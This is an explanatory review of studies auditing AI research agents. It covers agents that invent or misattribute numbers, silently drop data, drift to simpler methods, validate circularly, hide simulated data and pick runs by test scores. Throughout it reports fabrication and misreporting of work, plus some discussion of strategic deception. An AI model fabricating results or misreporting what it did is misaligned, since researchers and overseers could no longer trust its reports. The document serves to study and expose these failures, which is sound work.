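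There is no sign that longer runs cause the mismatches, for instance by leaving messier records. Papers that failed the integrity check did come from longer runs, with a median of 9.2 hours compared with 2.3 hours for those that passed. But this association disappeared once Alfaqeeh and colleagues accounted for which agent had done the work and on which task. Some agents both take longer and report less accurately.

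### 256 numbers traced by hand

The judge's verdicts do not show whether an unsupported number was invented or taken from the wrong experiment. To find out, Alfaqeeh and colleagues sampled 256 numbers from 18 of the papers and traced them by hand. For each number, the annotator saw the sentence or table cell containing it and the three closest matches in the run files, and could also open other files.

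| Label | Meaning | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable | The files give this value for the quantity the paper describes | 158 |
| Wrong source | The value occurs only as some other quantity | 47 |
| Not found | Nothing in the files supports the value | 6 |
| Not a claim | The number is a setting, such as a tolerance, or an extraction error | 45 |

That leaves 211 reported results, of which 53 were unsupported, and 47 of those 53 (89%) had the wrong source. The sample deliberately included many numbers that an automated checker had already matched to their source. Correcting for this lowers the wrong-source share to 81%.

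Agents repeatedly mislabeled results. They reported a standard deviation as a mean error, or one seed's result as an average over three. One paper reported a fidelity of 0.9992 for its proposed method, but that score belonged to the baseline.

The labels seem fairly reliable. A second annotator independently labelled 48 of the numbers. The two annotators' agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.75 at first and 0.89 after the first annotator corrected four labels that broke the written rules. When the first annotator relabelled 20 numbers from earlier in the study, five labels changed, all to "wrong source", so the original labels, if anything, undercounted the agents' errors. Both annotators belonged to the research team, but neither saw the checker's verdicts.

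A bigger difficulty is that an invented number can match something in the files by chance, and an annotator may then label it as having the wrong source. The altered numbers suggest how often such matches occur. Even when Alfaqeeh and colleagues ignored bulk data such as long arrays, 72% of the altered numbers matched something. At that rate, if agents had invented all 53 unsupported numbers, about 38 would have matched by chance, compared with the 48 that actually matched.

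The excess suggests that misattribution is real, but chance could explain many of the matches. If every misattributed number matches something and 72% of the numbers with no source also do, then a rough estimate from this small sample is that about two thirds of the 53 were misattributed, not four in five. The recurring mistakes are evidence for a higher share, since a single seed's result reported as an average looks like a slip. Alfaqeeh and colleagues say that only a few matches were to unrelated lines. In one, a paper gave 1.57 as the factor by which a method increased the number of quantum gates, and the only match was a step that took 1.57 seconds.

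The annotators could not find six of the numbers in the files. Some were quotations from earlier papers, and others looked like values the agent had calculated while writing and never saved. Alfaqeeh and colleagues say that the files alone do not show that any of the six were fabricated.

The study also can't rule out the kind of fabrication that Chen and colleagues found. The annotators called a number traceable if it appeared in the right entry in the files, so a number from an entry full of simulated results would pass. The four-in-five figure therefore describes only how numbers get from the files to the paper, not how often the files record experiments that never happened.

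### Invention in literature reports

Deep research agents can invent data even though they run no experiments. In *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) studied about 1,000 reports written by these agents. They created FINDER, a benchmark of 100 detailed tasks with checklists, and DEFT, a scheme that sorts the failures into 14 categories. The largest category, with 18.95% of all classified failures, was "strategic content fabrication", which covers invented methods, data and case studies that make a report look rigorous.

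The share of reports containing fabrications could be higher or lower than 19%, because a report can have several failures. The category also includes made-up terms and references as well as invented results.

In other ways, the category is too narrow. One task asked for a review of 20 years of research on corrosion inhibitors for carbon steel, with statistics from publication databases. Perplexity's agent detected that it had no access to those databases, but it had already planned 11 chapters and filled them with invented material. Zhang and colleagues classified this as rigid planning, though it is also a clear example of fabrication.

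The tasks may have encouraged some of this. One required interviews with five to eight industry experts, which an agent that only searches the web cannot conduct. The agent could have said so and left the section out, but then it would not have delivered what the prompt asked for. The agents in MLR-Bench faced a similar problem when their experiments failed and they still had to produce a paper with results.

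Zhang and colleagues found that fabrication tended to occur in the same reports as poor information gathering. Newer agents may have less trouble finding information. *DeepWeb-Bench* (2026) tested nine frontier models on research questions that require many sources, and attributed only 12–14% of errors to retrieval and more than 70% to derivation and calibration. The benchmark does not measure fabrication, so it can't show whether agents now fabricate less.

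### How many runs contain an unsupported claim

In AutoResearchEval, Fei and colleagues found that 60.5% of their 800 runs contained at least one claim that no experiment or other step in the run supported. This figure includes claims other than invented numbers, such as a contribution that the agent listed in its paper but never implemented.

Fei and colleagues count invented evidence as a separate category, which covers hallucinated sources and citations as well as numbers for experiments that never happened. It makes up about a sixth of the failures they classify under grounding, or roughly 5% of all failures in the audit. Its frequency varies much more between models than that of unsupported claims in general.

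A single fault counts against the whole run, so the error rate looks worse per run than per number. The 99 papers from Into the Unknown that Alfaqeeh and colleagues analysed with software contain 14,577 numerical claims, or about 147 each. If each number had an independent 1% chance of being unsupported, 77% of papers this size would contain at least one unsupported number.

### Whether fabrication implies intent

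When people accuse a human scientist of fabrication, they usually mean that the scientist knew the result was false, but when the word is applied to an agent, it can simply mean that no experiment produced the result. Zhang and colleagues go further and call the behaviour "strategic", as do Chen and colleagues, who suspect that the agent has learned to generate plausible results to get around computational problems. Alfaqeeh and colleagues treat fabrication as a question of intent and misattribution as a question of record-keeping.

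Result files can show that a number has no source, but not why. A full log also records the order of events. If an error message precedes a script that simulates the results, the agent had evidence of the failure when it wrote the script. If the paper then presents the simulated output as real, the agent has omitted a failure it could have reported. That omission matters more than the motive to someone deciding whether to trust the paper.

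This does not show that the agents intended to deceive. A model trained to complete tasks might fill in an empty table, as it might finish an incomplete function, because a finished product usually comes next. Chen and colleagues offer a similar explanation but did not test it. They observed that agents fabricated results even when told not to, but they give no rate for the same tasks without that instruction, so their results do not show whether it had any effect.

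Asking a model why it reported a false result is not a reliable way to find out. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite research showing that a model's stated reasoning need not reflect the process that produced its answer. They also cite a 2023 study in which language models strategically misreported their actions under pressure, so deception remains possible.

Researchers could get better evidence by giving agents the same failing experiment and telling only half of them that someone will audit the run files. If fabrication fell sharply among the agents told about the audit, carelessness would be a poor explanation.

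A similar test applies to misattributed numbers. Careless copying should make the new method look worse about as often as it makes it look better, so if nearly all the errors favoured the new method, carelessness alone would not explain them. Alfaqeeh and colleagues sorted the errors by where the numbers came from, not by which method they favoured. They think most are failures of record-keeping, and they compare them with mistakes by human researchers. A 2016 study they cite used software to recompute roughly 250,000 p-values from psychology papers and found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers.

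## Code that runs but tests the wrong thing

A number in a paper can match the right entry in the run files and still be wrong. The code that produced it may have dropped part of the data, or tested something other than the hypothesis, without raising an error.

### Why silent errors outlast crashes

When a script crashes, the model gets an error message and can keep editing the code until it runs. But a script that joins two tables on the wrong column can run without an error, so nothing prompts the model to check it, and later steps build on the wrong result.

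Agents are also worse at noticing faults that produce no error message. *RITE* (2026), a benchmark for e-commerce agents, compares matched cases in which a tool fails either openly or silently. Claude Opus 4.8 noticed 57.9% of the open errors but only 33.6% of the silent ones. For GPT-5.5, the rates were 59.4% and 28.0%. These were faults in the tools, so the rates may differ for bugs in the agent's own code.

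*Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) audited DS-STAR, a data-analysis agent that repeatedly checks its own work. Running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DS-STAR scored zero on 580 of 1,054 tasks. In 405 of those 580 (38% of all tasks), it delivered a normal-looking wrong answer without reporting a problem. It delivered nothing in only 84.

Many of these errors are simple. One agent was supposed to put two top-five lists side by side but merged them without specifying which rows belonged together, so the software paired every row of one list with every row of the other and returned a tidy table of 25 rows. Another agent lost a year of data by using an inner join, which keeps only rows with a match in both tables. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) describes similar cases, including an agent that reported excluding trial accounts when its query included them.

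Yan and colleagues also built a system that checks each operation against the data and rejects invalid ones, such as a merge that doesn't specify how the rows correspond. Faulty transformations affected 3.7% of its delivered answers, compared with 12.4% of DS-STAR's. The share of answers that used the wrong scope or selection of data differed less, at 15.6% compared with 17.6%. Software can easily detect that a merge is about to turn two five-row lists into 25 rows, but deciding which years or customers a question refers to requires understanding the question.

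### How one line can reverse a result

Suppose an agent is testing whether tutoring helps students pass an exam. The study randomly assigns half of its 1,000 students to tutoring, and under the plan, anyone who misses the exam counts as not passing. The exam file lists only the students who took the exam. The agent combines it with the list of all students using the merge command in pandas, a Python library. By default, this command performs an inner join, which drops every student without an exam record.

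| | Tutored | Not tutored | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students in the study | 500 | 500 | |
| Sat the exam | 380 | 480 | |
| Passed | 304 | 336 | |
| Pass rate from the agent's code | 80.0% | 70.0% | +10.0 points |
| Pass rate as planned | 60.8% | 67.2% | −6.4 points |

The agent reports that tutoring raises the pass rate by 10 points, but by the planned measure, tutoring lowers it by 6.4 points. Both differences are statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so a significance test would not reveal the error. The 80% is also correct for the students who sat the exam. The clearest sign of the mistake is that the merged table has 860 rows instead of 1,000, which the agent will notice only if it prints the count and knows what it should be.

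Fei and colleagues found cases of this kind in their 800 runs. One agent simulated the concentration of free zinc in cells. It cited a normal range of 10 to 100 picomolar in its report, but its simulated normal cell had 0.46. The agent therefore reported that the level in cancer cells, which reached 602 picomolar, was up to 1,300 times the normal level. With a baseline in the range it had cited, the level would have been about 6 to 60 times normal.

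Another agent calculated a study's statistical power, its chance of detecting a real effect. The agent counted a factor of six twice and got 23%, when the standard formula gives about 8–14%. The study was too small either way, so the broad conclusion still held. But in its self-review, the agent missed the bug and called this calculation "the most publishable insight in the paper".

### Code that differs from the described method

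Fei and colleagues found that in 72.1% of their runs, the code differed from the method the agent claimed to use. In the most serious cases, the code kept little more than the method's name. One agent studied the gravitational waves that a small object gives off as it spirals into a large black hole. It claimed to use second-order self-force theory, a difficult calculation of how the small object's own gravity alters its path, and cited a real paper that had done this calculation.

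The code contained no such calculation. It added a short polynomial, handwritten by the agent, to a simpler model. The versions with and without the polynomial came to differ by about 2.5 to 2.9 radians, and the agent concluded that second-order theory was "strictly mandatory" for LISA, a planned gravitational-wave detector in space. But that difference depended on the polynomial's coefficients, so it was not evidence about the theory.

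It is unclear how often the difference is this serious. The category's definition requires a fundamental difference, but there is no separate measure of how strictly the judge applied that requirement. Many of the mismatches in *Into the Unknown* were small.

Code can also match its description and still not answer the question. Fei and colleagues found experiments that did not test the stated hypothesis in 52.5% of runs. For one task, the published answer was a hazard ratio, which compares how quickly two groups develop a disease. The agent simulated patients with a yes-or-no label for heart disease but no dates, so it could not calculate a hazard ratio. However, agents could not see the published answers, so in some apparent mismatches, the agent may have reasonably chosen a different question.

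### Validation that cannot fail

Circular validation means testing a claim on data that already contain the claim as an assumption. Fei and colleagues report circular validation or other unintended shortcuts in 69.0% of runs.

One task required an agent to learn from sparse, noisy observations how a system changes over time. The system was Lorenz-96, a well-known set of equations for a simplified atmosphere. The agent recognised it and wrote the equations into its code, with the standard value of 8 for their main parameter. The code also estimated this parameter from the data and got 8.004, but it replaced any estimate close to 8 with exactly 8.

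One agent's forecasts had an error of 0.0, compared with 0.21 for the best published method. No method that learns from noisy data could reach zero error. The agent had regenerated the test data using the same equations, starting points and time step that produced them. In its notes, the agent called this "ordinary model identification", but the judge marked the result as invalid. Because the task had a numerical target, the shortcut raised the agent's score.

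On open-ended tasks, agents often create their own data. One agent studied which barrier most discourages small British firms from adopting digital technology. It built a simulation and chose a weight for each barrier by hand. Removing the skills barrier helped most in the simulation, which followed directly from the weights. To check whether this ranking was robust, the agent varied the same weights by up to 40%, and skills stayed first 68% of the time. That test could only show how sensitive the ranking was to the agent's own guesses.

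Circular validation can also produce a negative result. An agent testing methods for detecting slip first simulated data on which the methods reached 100% accuracy. It then made the slip signal much weaker, found that no model exceeded 85%, and declared the hypothesis refuted. It had considered that its data might be harder than real data but dismissed the idea. In both versions, the result depended mainly on how difficult the agent had made the data.

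Simulated data are still useful for testing code, because the programmer knows the right answer and can check whether the code recovers it, but they can't establish what is true of real firms or patients. Readers can take this limit into account if the paper discloses that the data were simulated, but AI Scientist-v2 and Agent Laboratory sometimes failed to disclose it.

### Four attempts at an autonomous paper

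Agents also replace a method with a simpler one when a run gets difficult. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, call this implementation drift. In their system, six Gemini 2.5 Pro agents handled ideas, planning and evaluation, while Claude Code wrote the code, ran the experiments and drafted the papers. Of the four machine-learning ideas they tried, three failed during the experiments or their evaluation. The fourth became a paper at Agents4Science 2025, which required AI systems as first authors and accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions.

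They describe six recurring failure modes.

| Failure mode | Example |
|---|---|
| Defaults from training data | The agent kept returning to an unmaintained game library after instructions to use another |
| Implementation drift | It replaced the planning method under study with a simpler one |
| Loss of context | It made up training settings instead of using those in the plan |
| Overexcitement | It declared a hypothesis validated when the experiment had used dummy rewards |
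| Insufficient domain knowledge | It continued with a comparison although its baseline scored 95% below published results |
| Weak scientific taste | It ran one seed on a test so easy that both methods scored perfectly |

The clearest case of drift involved a world model, a learned simulator that a program uses to plan its actions. The idea was to train the simulator together with a planner that searches a tree of possible moves, so that the planner's mistakes would improve the simulator. The planner could handle only one situation at a time, but the training loop gave it batches. After an hour, the run had completed less than 1% of its steps, and it kept hitting the cloud service's time limits.

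Claude Code treated the slowness as an error to fix. It rewrote the training script to use an actor-critic method, a standard approach in which one network chooses actions and another estimates how good they are. It wrote in its log that this preserved the project's "core" idea, but it had removed the tree search. The new script ran, and a paper based on its output could easily have credited the results to the original method, but the evaluation agent noticed that the method's name no longer matched the algorithm.

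In another failed attempt, the agent had to rebuild a baseline called Dreamer, which learns a world model from images, and add a new training signal to it. Its first two versions of the image decoder produced images of 31×31 and 79×79 pixels instead of 64×64, and it corrected them. But two mistakes that don't produce error messages by themselves remained. The agent passed zeros to the program in place of the real rewards, so the part that estimates rewards had nothing to learn. A misplaced command also cut off the new training signal before it reached the decoder, so the experiment could not test the idea.

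Repairing a crash can create a silent error. The weather-forecasting agent did this by accident when it fixed a sum but not its divisor. With drift, the agent drops the hard part of the method because that is the quickest way to get a script that finishes.

Disclosing a simplification helps only if the conclusion takes it into account. In a robot-grasping task from Fei and colleagues' audit, an agent reduced the images from 4056×3040 pixels to 64×64 and trained for 12 epochs instead of 139. Its robot picked nothing up, while the published method succeeded 82–91% of the time. The agent listed these changes to the method but still declared the hypothesis "falsified in its strong form". Fei and colleagues do not count unannounced simplifications separately, so nobody has a good estimate of how common they are.

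As a project grows, an agent can lose track of early decisions because they end up far back in the text it has to process, or in files it doesn't reopen. Trehan and Chopra saw the coding agent choose new training settings for a baseline instead of using the ones in the plan. It also called functions with the wrong arguments and calculated metrics inconsistently. A wrong argument often causes a crash, but a baseline trained with different settings still runs and gets a different score, which can look like a difference between methods.

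The loss of context also affected the writing. The agent outlined the paper from recent results without returning to the original idea, and the draft read like a list of experiments with no motivation. Trehan and Chopra added a shared settings file and had the agent write a log after each session. This helped, but the logs and other files piled up and needed managing too.

The accepted paper reported a negative result about detecting jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. Trehan and Chopra had chosen the idea because it looked feasible, and it mostly required data analysis rather than a complicated new model. People also had to identify degenerate outputs and tone down the paper's claims. The study covered only four ideas, all attempted with models from 2025, so it shows how these failures happen but not how often, a limit of the sample that Trehan and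 Chopra acknowledge.

### Tasks with a known answer

Agents do much better when somebody has already designed the analysis. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, June 2026) tested two agents on 54 papers from political science, sociology, psychology and communication. The agents received the original data and code, but not the paper, and had to reproduce specific results. For 211 of the benchmark's 221 tasks, people had run the code three times and got identical results. The other ten were impossible because data or code were missing, and the correct response was to say so.

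| Average of three runs | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.3-Codex) |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks correct | 93.4% | 62.1% |
| Papers with every task correct | 78.0% | 35.8% |
| Tasks with no answer | 0% | 17.8% |
| Correct among tasks with an answer | 93.4% | 75.5% |

Much of the original code would not run as supplied because packages were missing or file paths existed only on the researchers' computers. Claude Code fixed every such problem, so its remaining errors, on about 7% of tasks, were all silent. Codex left more tasks unfinished and gave wrong answers on about 20% of all tasks. An agent that is better at fixing crashes can thus make fewer errors overall, while a larger share of them are silent.

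Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, set a harder test by withholding the code. They gave agents the data and a description of the methods from each of 48 social-science papers, and empty results tables to fill in. For the three best agents, about 85–91% of the regression coefficients had the same sign as in the original. The best agent, GPT-5.4 in a harness called OpenCode, got more than 80% of its coefficients within 1.96 original standard errors of the original values, roughly the usual margin of uncertainty.

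Kohler and colleagues traced most of the discrepancies to incomplete descriptions of methods in the papers, and fewer to the agents. A language model made these attributions, so the exact split is uncertain. The finding is still plausible, because an agent has to guess when a paper omits, for example, how missing values were handled.

### Why reproduction does not validate new work

In a reproduction, other researchers have already chosen the question, the data and most of the method. In *FIRE-Bench* (2026), agents try to rediscover published findings and have to plan more of the work themselves. Most of their errors are in planning, such as departing from the method or the goal, or in the conclusions they draw. An agent's success at running someone else's analysis is little evidence that it can plan a study or draw sound conclusions.

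In *Plausible but Wrong*, Rawat and Flek (2026) tested CMBAgent, an open-source research agent, on 14 well-specified astrophysics calculations with reference solutions. It scored 0.85 out of 1 when given the software's documentation, and its main failure was writing valid code that returned inaccurate numbers. They also gave it four research problems, two of which the data could not settle. One asked for the universe's expansion rate from supernova data alone. Intrinsically fainter supernovae in a faster-expanding universe fit those data as well as brighter ones in a slower-expanding universe, so a good agent would report that the rate is undetermined. Across the four problems, CMBAgent frequently produced physically inconsistent estimates without flagging them.

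A known answer also helps an agent that can see it. When Alizadeh and colleagues added the original paper to the files, Claude Code's accuracy on the ten impossible tasks fell from 100% to 63.3%, because it tended to copy the published number instead of reporting that it could not reproduce the result. Kohler and colleagues hid the results because agents in early versions of their study often copied them. Even without copying, an agent that knows the answer can keep debugging until its output matches. In a new analysis, it has no known answer to check against and may stop at the first plausible number.

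Matching a paper's result does not show that the result is right, either. If the original researchers had made the mistake in the tutoring example, an agent that reported the 10-point gain would count as successful.

An agent can test a new analysis on simulated data, where it knows the right answer. In the tutoring example, it could generate students with a set effect of tutoring and check that its code recovers that effect. But if it gives every simulated student an exam record, the merge drops nobody and the faulty code passes. The test catches the error only if some simulated students miss the exam, a possibility the agent had already overlooked when it wrote the merge.

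## Weak baselines and selective reporting

A paper's main comparison can mislead even when the paper describes its code accurately and attributes every number to the right experiment. One method's lead over another depends on which runs the agent reports, how much work it put into the baseline, and which benchmark it chose, and the agent can make all of these choices to favour its own method without writing anything false.

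### The arithmetic of selection

Two runs of the same training script usually get slightly different scores because they use different random seeds. Suppose a new method and its baseline both average 80% accuracy, and single runs vary around that average with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. An agent runs the baseline once and the new method 20 times, then reports the new method's best score. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 20 averages 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, or about 1.5 points. The agent will typically report about 81.5% against 80%, although the two methods are equally good.

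For n runs, the expected lead of the best one, in standard deviations, is:

c(n) = n ∫ z φ(z) Φ(z)ⁿ⁻¹ dz

Here φ is the normal density and Φ(z) is the probability that a run scores below z. Any of the n runs can be the best, and a run at z is the best only if the other n − 1 all score lower.

| Runs | Expected lead of the best run (standard deviations) | Apparent gain if the noise is 0.8 points |
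|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.0 |

Most of the spurious gain comes from the first few runs, so an agent doesn't need a huge budget to produce it. The new method will also win almost every time. All 21 runs in the example come from the same distribution, so the baseline's single run has a 1 in 21 chance of being the best, and the best of the new method's 20 runs beats it in the other 95% of cases.

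Picking the best run separately for each dataset inflates scores more than picking one run for all of them. Suppose the agent tests every run on four datasets, each with independent noise of 0.8 points. If it picks the run with the best average, the noise in that average is only 0.4 points, and the expected gain from selection is about 0.75. If it picks the best run for each dataset, each score rises by about 1.5 points, and so does the average. That average may be higher than any single trained model achieved.

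Running a method 20 times is good practice if the paper reports the mean. It is also normal to choose a run by its score on validation data, which researchers set aside for such choices, and then report that run's test score. The chosen model may really be better than the models from the other runs, but that doesn't make the method better than a baseline that was run only once. A new set of runs would show this, since their expected average is still 80%.

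### Baselines that nobody tuned

A poorly tuned baseline is harder to expose because the false advantage can be replicated. Most methods have settings that someone has to choose, such as the learning rate. Suppose two methods are equally good, and each one's score varies across settings with a standard deviation of 2 points. An agent tries 20 configurations of its own method, keeps the best, and leaves the baseline on its defaults. If those defaults are average, the new method will lead by about 3.7 points. Anyone who reruns both scripts will find the same lead, because the difference between those two configurations is real. The lead disappears only when someone tunes the baseline as thoroughly as the new method.

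Some agents make the more obvious mistake of leaving the baseline broken, as happened with the LSTM in the building-energy run. The judge in *Into the Unknown* rarely failed a paper on the criteria about honest baselines, but this is weak evidence that the baselines were tuned, because a paper can honestly describe an untuned one.

There is little direct evidence on how much agents tune their baselines. It should be fairly easy to collect, since an auditor could count in the run files how many configurations the agent tried for each method. When researchers supply the baseline scores, as in the experiments described next, the agent has no baselines to tune.

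### Choosing among 20 benchmarks

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested AI Scientist-v2 and Agent Laboratory in four controlled experiments, covering benchmark choice, data leakage, metric choice and post-hoc selection. The tests that produced impossible accuracies were part of this study.

The Symbolic Pattern Reasoning task was invented because a language model may have memorised real benchmarks, and because an agent might choose a real benchmark for being well known rather than easy. Each item is a sequence of symbols, each with one of four shapes and one of four colours. A hidden rule accepts a sequence only if it meets several conditions. A condition can be specific, such as "exactly three triangles" or "the fourth symbol is red", or it can concern whether a count is even or odd, or which of two shapes appears first. The agent has to design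 a program that learns the rule from labelled examples.

For the first experiment, Luo and colleagues built 20 benchmarks of increasing difficulty. Each had a more complex rule, a larger set of symbols or longer sequences than the one before. They gave the benchmarks random five-letter names to hide their difficulty, shuffled the list for every run, and asked the agent to pick four. The agent also saw a made-up "state of the art" score for each benchmark, which was higher for the easier ones. In a control condition, they removed these scores so that nothing could reveal the difficulty.

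Agent Laboratory usually chose the first four benchmarks on the list, whatever they were. It made an explicit selection in 945 of 1,000 runs, and it chose the first four in 82.4% of those. Without the scores, the figure was 79.6%. A random choice would produce that set about once in 4,845 runs.

AI Scientist-v2 used the scores. Luo and colleagues had it generate 1,000 research ideas with the scores visible and 1,000 with them hidden. 350 ideas named their benchmarks when the scores were visible, compared with 308 when they were hidden.

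| Difficulty | Share of choices with scores shown | Share of choices with scores hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 47.1% | 18.0% |
| Moderate | 16.4% | 17.9% |
| Standard | 11.5% | 22.6% |
| Hard | 9.0% | 18.2% |
| Extreme | 15.9% | 23.3% |

The choices are consistent with picking at random when the scores are hidden, but nearly half fall in the easiest group when the scores are shown. A paper that tests its method mainly on easy benchmarks will report high accuracies and reveal little about where the method fails.

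It is less clear that AI Scientist-v2 was trying to look good. It was instructed to beat the listed scores, and there is little room to do that on a benchmark where earlier methods already do very well. An agent trying to claim a record might do better with a harder benchmark and a low score to beat. AI Scientist-v2 may instead have treated a high score as a sign of a good or well-established benchmark.

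Luo and colleagues also report that neither system favoured benchmarks on which its own method did well. This finding covers only the initial choice of benchmarks. They stopped Agent Laboratory after it had prepared the data, having found in a pilot that its choices did not change later, and they never ran AI Scientist-v2's ideas, so neither system had results to select by. Testing whether an agent would run its method on six benchmarks and then drop the two where it lost would take a different experiment. Luo and colleagues also prompted the systems to justify their choice by how the benchmarks "align with your algorithm's strengths", which makes the finding slightly harder to interpret.

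### A test for peeking at the answers

The second experiment looked for data leakage. Luo and colleagues secretly flipped a fraction of the labels, so that some sequences the rule accepts carried the label "reject" and the reverse. If a program applies the true rule correctly to a share a of the sequences, and 20% of the test labels are wrong, its expected score is:

0.8a + 0.2(1 − a) = 0.2 + 0.6a

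With 20% of the test labels flipped at random, a perfect program scores 80% and random guessing scores 50%. No method can be expected to exceed 80% without using the test labels, because the flips have no pattern to learn. With 30% of the labels flipped, the limit is 70%. The test set had 10,000 items, so luck should move a perfect program's score by only about half a point, and a score well above the limit means that the agent used the test labels or did not use the intended test set.

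Each system did 20 runs, half with 20% label noise and half with 30%. The validation and test labels were noisy in every run, and the training labels were noisy in some.

Agent Laboratory exceeded the 70% limit once, with a score of 71%. Its code had used only a subset of the data, which makes a lucky score more likely. In another run it created a synthetic dataset, and the reason recorded in the log was faster training or prototyping. It did not disclose the change in either paper.

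AI Scientist-v2 exceeded the limit in five runs. One scored 80.3%, which could be chance, one scored 97.5%, and three scored 100%. In all five, the system had reduced the supplied data or generated its own, and it sometimes omitted this from its papers. A large random sample of the noisy data could not yield 100%, so the perfect scores presumably came from clean data that the system had generated.

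Luo and colleagues set out to find whether either system trained on the test data, and found no case of it. But the 80% limit alone could miss this kind of leakage when a program was poor. Seven of Agent Laboratory's 20 runs scored below 54%, barely better than guessing, and a leak that raised a program's score from 60% to 70% would have stayed under the limit. More recently, Alfaqeeh and colleagues also found in *Into the Unknown* that papers almost never failed the criteria for test-set leakage.

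### Two metrics that disagree

An agent can also flatter its method by calculating several metrics and reporting the best. To test for this, Luo and colleagues needed two equally defensible metrics that would disagree on demand, so they invented those as well. Shape-weighted accuracy gives each sequence a weight equal to the number of different shapes in it:

shape-weighted accuracy = (total weight of correctly classified sequences) / (total weight of all sequences)

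In shape-weighted accuracy, a sequence with four different shapes counts four times as much as a sequence with one. Colour-weighted accuracy does the same with colours. In the first version of the test, the researchers flipped 30% of the labels among sequences with all four shapes, which lowers the shape-weighted score more. In the second version, they did this to sequences with all four colours. A simple baseline program scored 68.0% by shape and 71.5% by colour in the first version, and 66.6% by shape and 61.6% by colour in the second. An agent could make its results look better by reporting only the colour-weighted score in the first version and only the shape-weighted score in the second.

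The metrics Agent Laboratory reported depended on which one the prompt named first. When the prompt named shape-weighted accuracy first, the system reported only that metric in all 20 runs, including the ten where it was the lower of the two. Its logs show that it made this choice while planning, before it had any results. When the prompt named colour-weighted accuracy first, it reported both metrics in 17 of 20 runs. In the other three, it reported only the shape-weighted score, and all three were in the version where that score was higher. This fits selective reporting, but with ten runs per condition, a difference of three to zero could easily be chance.

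AI Scientist-v2 reported both metrics in 22 of its 40 runs. In two others it reported only the shape-weighted metric, which gave the lower score both times. In the remaining 16 it reported neither, and instead used an F1 score, the training loss or a measure it devised itself. Luo and colleagues conclude that neither system misused metrics deliberately, which seems right for the two metrics provided. The experiment controlled only those two, so it can't show whether the substitutes happened to make the method look better.

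### Swapping the test scores

The fourth experiment produced the clearest evidence of bias. Both systems generate several candidate experiments and use a language model to decide which to develop or report. To test what drives that decision, Luo and colleagues took 20 projects and picked five candidates from each that ranked in the same order on every score. They then made a second version of each set in which they reversed only the test scores, so the candidate with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score.

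A system that selects only by training and validation scores would make the same choices in both versions. Each system chose 200 times per version, ten times for each project.

| Rank on training and validation scores | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist-v2, original | AI Scientist-v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
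| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

AI Scientist-v2 never chose the fifth candidate in the original version, but chose it about half the time when it had the best test score. Agent Laboratory still picked the first candidate more often than any other, so the test scores influenced its decisions but did not fully determine them. The difference may be partly because Agent Laboratory scores each candidate separately, while AI Scientist-v2 sees all five at once and can compare their test scores directly.

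AI Scientist-v2 could have avoided the first candidate in the reversed version for a legitimate reason, because excellent validation scores followed by a terrible test score can indicate a bug. But a test score far above the validation score is just as suspicious, and the system seemed to favor candidates with that pattern. The ten repetitions on each project are not independent, so the tiny p-values that Luo and colleagues report overstate the certainty of the result, though this hardly matters when the shift is from 0% to 49%.

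The experiment measures a preference, not its effect on published numbers. If a system always reported the candidate with the best test score out of five equally good ones, the expected inflation would be 1.16 standard deviations, according to the table at the start of this section.

### Selection built into the harness

Much of the fault in both of these systems lies in their design. The harness gives the model the test results and prompts it to pick the most promising candidate. A careful model could ignore the test scores, but a developer could also withhold them until the choice is final. If post-hoc selection rose after a change of harness, that would therefore not mean the underlying model had become less honest.

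People who evaluate agents also build selection into their procedures. *InnoGym* (2025), a benchmark for how innovative agents are, runs each agent three times on a task and reports the best score among the valid submissions. *InnoGym* discloses this and does it for every agent, so it isn't deceptive, but it favours erratic agents. If two agents have the same average but standard deviations of 1 and 3 points, reporting the best of three raises the steadier agent's score by 0.85 points and the erratic one's by 2.5. It also hides failures, because an agent that submits something valid only half the time will still have a score on 87.5% of tasks.

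A harness can also make it harder to select lucky results. The AI company Prime Intellect asked agents to find ways of training a model to a given quality in fewer steps. Its rules required the mean loss, a measure of prediction error, to fall below 3.28 by a statistically significant margin, so one lucky run would not count as a record. An agent that tries a hundred useless ideas can still produce a false record, because about one of them will pass a 1% significance test by luck, unless the required margin accounts for the number of ideas.

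How many runs would a fair comparison need? For the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real gain, a standard approximation is:

runs of each method ≈ 16 × (standard deviation / gain)²

With noise of 0.8 points, detecting a real gain of half a point takes about 41 runs of each method. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), which compares coding agents, gives similar numbers based on measured noise. Detecting the model upgrade it studied would take about 21 runs of each version, and telling the agents apart would take between 39 and 113 runs of each. Averaging over many runs does not remove every kind of selection. The agents' improvements shrank by two thirds on data from a later year than the one they tuned on.

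### Selection by the model

The best-documented case of an agent making the selection itself comes from InnovationEval, a test by the research organisation Epoch AI. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each got 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a training technique that would beat a strong baseline. The point of comparison was a recently published technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

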